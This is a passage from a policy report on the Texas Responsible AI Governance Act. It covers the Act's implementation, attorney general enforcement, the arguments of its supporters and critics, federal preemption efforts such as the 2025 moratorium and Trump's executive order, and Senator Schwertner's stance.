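State officials have made the most progress on the rules for government. In February the Department of Information Resources adopted the code of ethics and minimum standards that SB 1964 requires. It also published a notice template called "AI System Facts" and began asking agencies which of their applications use AI, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. Tony Sauerhoff, who runs the department, told its board that the template satisfies both SB 1964 and the Act.

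GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reported that appointments to the Council were still pending in the summer of 2026, according to Sauerhoff. The Act sets no deadline for these appointments.

The Council is separate from the board that SB 1964 created to advise state agencies. Abbott filled all eight of that board's seats in November 2025, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025).

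The two sandboxes are just as easy to confuse. SB 1964's sandbox, which is for government, had begun working with six state agencies by the summer. Driscoll found no announced participants as of June 5 in the Act's own sandbox, which is for private companies.

The attorney general had until September 1 to set up the complaint system. The Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* now lists AI systems among the subjects of the office's privacy complaint form, so he appears to have added AI to an existing form, though it is unclear when. The office warns consumers that it may never contact them again about a complaint. It could receive many, since the attorney general reported that a privacy portal opened in July 2024 drew more than 2,000 complaints in about a year.

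By June 5, the attorney general had not sued anyone or won any penalties under the Act, according to Driscoll. This is weak evidence about whether companies obey it, because a company that corrects a violation within 60 days of being notified avoids a lawsuit, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the notice. The attorney general's power to demand documents under the Act also depends on the complaint system, which he did not have to open until September.

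Attorney General Ken Paxton can also use an older consumer protection law, the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which is often easier to use. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) describes his increasing reliance on it against technology companies, citing his lawsuits against Roblox, TikTok and Sony and his investigations of AI companies. In 2024 he used the same law to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI for health care, over its claims about accuracy. The settlement required the company to disclose how it measured accuracy and to tell customers about its products' known limitations.

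Driscoll notes that this older law has a lower standard of proof than the Act. If an attorney general can win by showing that a company's advertising was deceptive, there is little reason to try to prove what its developers intended. Schwertner's committee must report on how the Act is working, but it may therefore have no court rulings under the Act to study.

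## Who supported and opposed the Act, and can it survive federal preemption?

Few groups opposed the narrowed bill outright. The debate was mostly about whether its rules were clear and who should enforce them, and critics on the right and left sometimes disliked the same provision for opposite reasons. The bigger threat to the Act comes from Republicans in Washington, who have tried since 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws. By early December 2026 they had not succeeded, and no federal body appears to have named the Act as a target.

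### Supporters and critics

When the House passed the bill in April 2025, the Texas Public Policy Foundation praised it as a "light touch framework" that gave businesses "clear rules of the road" and protected them from expensive lawsuits. The foundation's David Dunmoyer later said the bill sought "an environment of compliance rather than punishment" and spared companies a "litigious hellscape", according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*.

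The Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL), a business group that works to limit lawsuits, shared that relief but disliked how the bill would be enforced. It wanted a state agency to write clearer standards with businesses and punish violations through the usual administrative process. The case for clearer standards is weak for the bans, since a company should already know whether it is trying to discriminate, but stronger for health care providers' vague disclosure duty.

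The League also worried about developers with no real presence in Texas. If a Texas hospital used such a developer's software and the attorney general sued, the hospital might be "left holding the bag", because Texas courts would lack jurisdiction over the developer. Sherri Greenberg, an AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the attorney general could enforce the rules wherever a system was based. The League is right that the US Constitution limits Texas courts' jurisdiction over out-of-state defendants, whatever the Act says. But a hospital that innocently used bad software would lack the intent that the bans require, so it would rarely have a penalty to recover from the developer.

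Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked the bill's focus on "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios" but objected that people harmed by AI could not sue. He told The Texas Tribune that laws of this kind often amount to "a lot of nice words and sentiments". Dunmoyer responded by pointing to the complaint website and the attorney general, whom he called "a new sheriff in Texas' digital town". This only partly answers Welch's objection, because the attorney general can ignore a complaint and any penalty goes to the state.

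The wording of the ban on private suits may strengthen Welch's point. The Texas Legislature's final text provides no "basis for" a private suit over a violation of the Act "or any other law". A company sued under an older consumer law could argue that the plaintiff cannot use a breach of the Act to help prove her case. She could presumably still sue if the company's conduct broke the older law regardless of the Act.

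Texas Appleseed, a public interest group, did not necessarily oppose the bill but had doubts about the sandbox. Texas Scorecard reported that Ann Baddour, who directs the group's work on financial services, suggested letting the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council examine participating companies, because bad practices might otherwise stay hidden until they had hurt people. Her proposal would have added an outside check to the companies' own quarterly reports, but the Council would have needed staff to carry it out.

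At the same hearing, Glenn Hamer of the Texas Association of Business said that Texas was already becoming a world leader in AI. Texas Scorecard did not report whether the association supported the bill.

The sharpest criticism came from Texas Policy Research, a group that favors limited government. While the bill was in Schwertner's committee, the group's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* called for an expiry date, exemptions for small businesses and open-source developers, and tighter limits on the Council. Months after the Act passed, the group's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* called it a "cautionary example" of a state building a costly bureaucracy.

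The complaint about cost is fair, because the budget board expected the Act to cost about $10.2 million a year even after the first two years. The point about small businesses is also fair, because the earlier drafts had exempted them. But the group was wrong to write that the Act imposes "heavy documentation requirements" on developers and deployers. Those requirements were in HB 1709.

Anton Dahbura of Johns Hopkins University, who was neutral on whether to regulate AI at all, told The Texas Tribune that AI is a broad set of techniques and that the law should hold people accountable for harm regardless of the tools they used. This sounds like the "outcomes-based approach" that Schwertner described on the Senate floor. However, the Act's bans apply only when someone uses AI, so they do not cover a landlord who discriminates with a spreadsheet. Dahbura's reasoning would favor better enforcement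 of general laws over a special law for AI.

### Is the Act too weak, or just workable?

The main dispute is over the Act's intent requirements, its 60-day cure period, and enforcement by the attorney general alone. Each has a different defense, and the cure period's is the weakest.

Intent requirements protect companies that cannot inspect what they buy. A restaurant owner who uses hiring software cannot realistically check its training data, and a law that punished her for unequal results might scare her away from a useful tool. Some employment laws already cover unintentional discrimination, so the Act does not have to cover it too.

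But they also excuse carelessness, such as poor testing or data that reflects old prejudices, and the Act does not require anyone to check for it. The bias audits that Schwertner's committee had recommended would have dealt with this problem without punishing honest mistakes.

A cure period usually protects people who break a rule by accident. The Act's bans already exclude accidents, so its cure period mainly helps companies that meant to do wrong. Suppose a landlord sets his screening software to reject applicants of one religion. If he turns the setting off within 60 days of the attorney general's notice, documents the change and revises his policies, he could avoid any penalty under the Act, and the applicants he rejected would get nothing under it. The attorney general could argue that the rejections cannot be cured, but the Act does not define a cure, so the landlord would have a decent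 argument too.

The cure period makes much more sense for the disclosure rules. A clinic that forgot to tell patients about its AI can fix the problem quickly, and fining it would achieve little. Limiting the cure period to such cases would have kept most of its benefit.

Welch feared that giving the attorney general exclusive power to enforce the Act would lead to too little enforcement, while the League feared too much. Both could turn out to be right under different attorneys general, because one elected official decides which cases to bring. Capriglione's October 2024 draft offered a middle course, a limited right to sue that he later dropped. It would have let people sue to stop an abuse when the attorney general was not interested, with much less money at stake than in an ordinary class action.

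Nearly every private company can comply with the Act, largely because most will never have to do anything. It is a reasonable tool against deliberate abuse but a poor one against negligence, and Welch's criticism is stronger than the League's.

### The ten-year moratorium

While Texas legislators were finishing the Act, the US House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws, including the Act, for ten years.

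The Senate was using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but each provision must directly affect the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws might not have met that requirement, so Ted Cruz rewrote it to let a state draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it stopped regulating AI for ten years. The Texas Tribune reported that the Act would probably have put Texas's access to the fund at risk. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned that a loophole also endangered $42 billion in broadband funding.

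Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. Opponents answered that Congress would suspend state rules without offering any to replace them. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator from McKinney, called Cruz's provision "federal overreach" and said it would stop Texas from enforcing protections against AI-generated child pornography. John Cornyn, the other US senator from Texas, also worried about the provision's effect on the new state law.

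Governor Abbott signed the bill on June 22, during this fight, and attached an unusual message. He wrote that he was signing because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". If Congress did forbid states to enforce AI laws, he would tell executive agencies to "take action necessary to ensure federal funding will not be compromised". Abbott was prepared to stop enforcing the Act to keep the money. He probably could not have made the attorney general go along, since voters elect the attorney general separately.

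The question did not arise because the Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported. The vote came on the night of June 30, after the Senate had rejected compromises that included a five-year version, according to Texas Scorecard. Earlier that day, Angela Paxton had written to Cruz and Cornyn, mentioning the Act by name and asking them not to "undo the important work Texas has already done".

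### Trump's order and the broadband money

In November 2025 President Trump asked Congress to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill. On November 24, Angela Paxton and 15 other state senators, eight of them Republicans and seven Democrats, wrote to Cruz and Cornyn again. They argued that a moratorium would make Texas's work on child pornography, privacy and discrimination "moot". They added that states could act faster than Congress in an emergency and "must not be handcuffed during a crisis", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws*.

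Texas Policy Research replied that small companies, unlike large corporations, cannot afford to follow fifty sets of rules. This is a good argument for a national standard but a weaker one against the Act, which requires very little of most companies. A pause would help consumers only if Congress used the time to pass legislation.

Without waiting for Congress, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that threatened state AI laws in two main ways. He directed the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose some of their money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program.

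The Texas Tribune reported that Texas had up to $3.3 billion from the program, but much less than that is at risk. The order cuts off only "non-deployment funds", the money available for purposes other than building networks, and only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", according to Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*. Federal officials had approved Texas's main construction plan a week before Trump signed the order. The state now expects to award $1.3 billion in BEAD money for construction, according to the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program*. That leaves at most about $2 billion at risk, and a second round of construction awards will reduce that amount.

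The Commerce Department missed its March 11, 2026, deadline for both the list and the funding rules, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that in September the agency that runs BEAD decided to spend some of the $21 billion remaining nationally on homes and businesses without service. But states were still waiting to learn how they could use the rest when a bipartisan group of senators demanded guidance, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Until the government writes those rules, it is hard to say what Texas could lose.

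### Has the federal government targeted the Act?

The only state law that Trump's order names is Colorado's AI Act, which required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had filed against the law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled, so the case did not settle whether such challenges can succeed.

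In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The group's president, Alan Butler, had made the same argument about Trump's order. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but it cannot cancel the state's law. Baker Botts' *March 2026* therefore advised companies that the Texas law remained fully enforceable unless a court intervened.

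Capriglione's March 2025 cuts probably help protect the Act. The administration's main complaint is that some states force developers to alter truthful outputs to avoid unequal results. HB 1709 was open to that complaint because, like Colorado's law, it required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Act bans discrimination only when it is intentional, so a developer does not have to change an accurate model just because its results differ between groups. The rule that health care providers must tell patients they use AI may be the most exposed to a challenge, since the order also objects to disclosure requirements that might violate the First Amendment. Even so, this disclosure is a fairly modest requirement.

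The order has an exception for child safety laws, which could protect the Act's bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and chatbots that imitate children. The Texas Tribune noted that it was unclear how this exception would work.

The administration can also influence states without suing them. Axios reported in April that the White House was pressing legislators in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. If Texas legislators try to strengthen the Act in 2027, they may face the same pressure.

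### What Congress might do

Only Congress could clearly override the Act, and it has moved slowly. In a four-page framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state laws, and according to Proskauer, it wanted Congress to pass one by the end of the year. A draft House bill from June would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Neither proposal had become law by late November.

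The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast reported that it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. States could keep their general laws, their rules for deployers and users, and their protections for minors.

Most of the Texas Act would survive that bill because the Act gives developers no such duties and its disclosure rules apply only to deployers. The attorney general can demand a system's "known limitations" only in an investigation, though a developer might argue that this power is still a kind of risk disclosure.

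In November Trahan proposed going further in the states' favor, with an approach called floor preemption. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Texas has almost no rules in those three areas, so the federal law would mostly add to the Act.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect differences among state laws to persist, though they think a federal standard is possible. A total ban on state AI laws looks much less likely than it did in 2025. The Act is more likely to coexist with a federal law than to be preempted by one, but Congress has not settled the wording of such a law, and the President can veto a bill he considers too generous to the states.

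### Schwertner's position on preemption

Schwertner has no known public statement on whether Congress should override state AI laws. He came closest at the committee hearing on HB 149, where he presented the bill as Texas's attempt to create guardrails for AI, according to The Texas Tribune, but he was not discussing federal power.

It is also unclear whether he signed Angela Paxton's November 2025 letter, because news reports give the number of signatories but do not name them all. Nine signatories were Republicans, so his party does not show whether he signed.

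Schwertner did not sign Paxton and colleagues' next letter, *Letter to Senator Cornyn & Senator Cruz* (March 20, 2026), in which 20 state senators objected to the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act. That version would have preempted conflicting state laws and dropped a duty on platforms to prevent harm to children. The senators preferred the US Senate version, which let states offer children greater protection. The signatories included Tan Parker, who wrote the law on government AI, and Lois Kolkhorst, who had argued with Schwertner over SB 815.

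His absence from that list is very weak evidence. He may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, or preferred not to criticize Cruz. The letter also concerned children's online safety and did not mention the Act. Attorney General Ken Paxton, who enforces the Act, also did not join 36 other attorneys general who opposed federal preemption of AI laws in late 2025, but that does not prove he wanted Congress to override the Act.

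In May 2025, while the Act was moving through the Texas Legislature, Congress was already considering the ten-year moratorium, which might have made the Act useless. Schwertner voted for the Act anyway, which suggests he thought Texas should have its own rules for the time being. His vote does not show what he would want if Congress passed a national standard.
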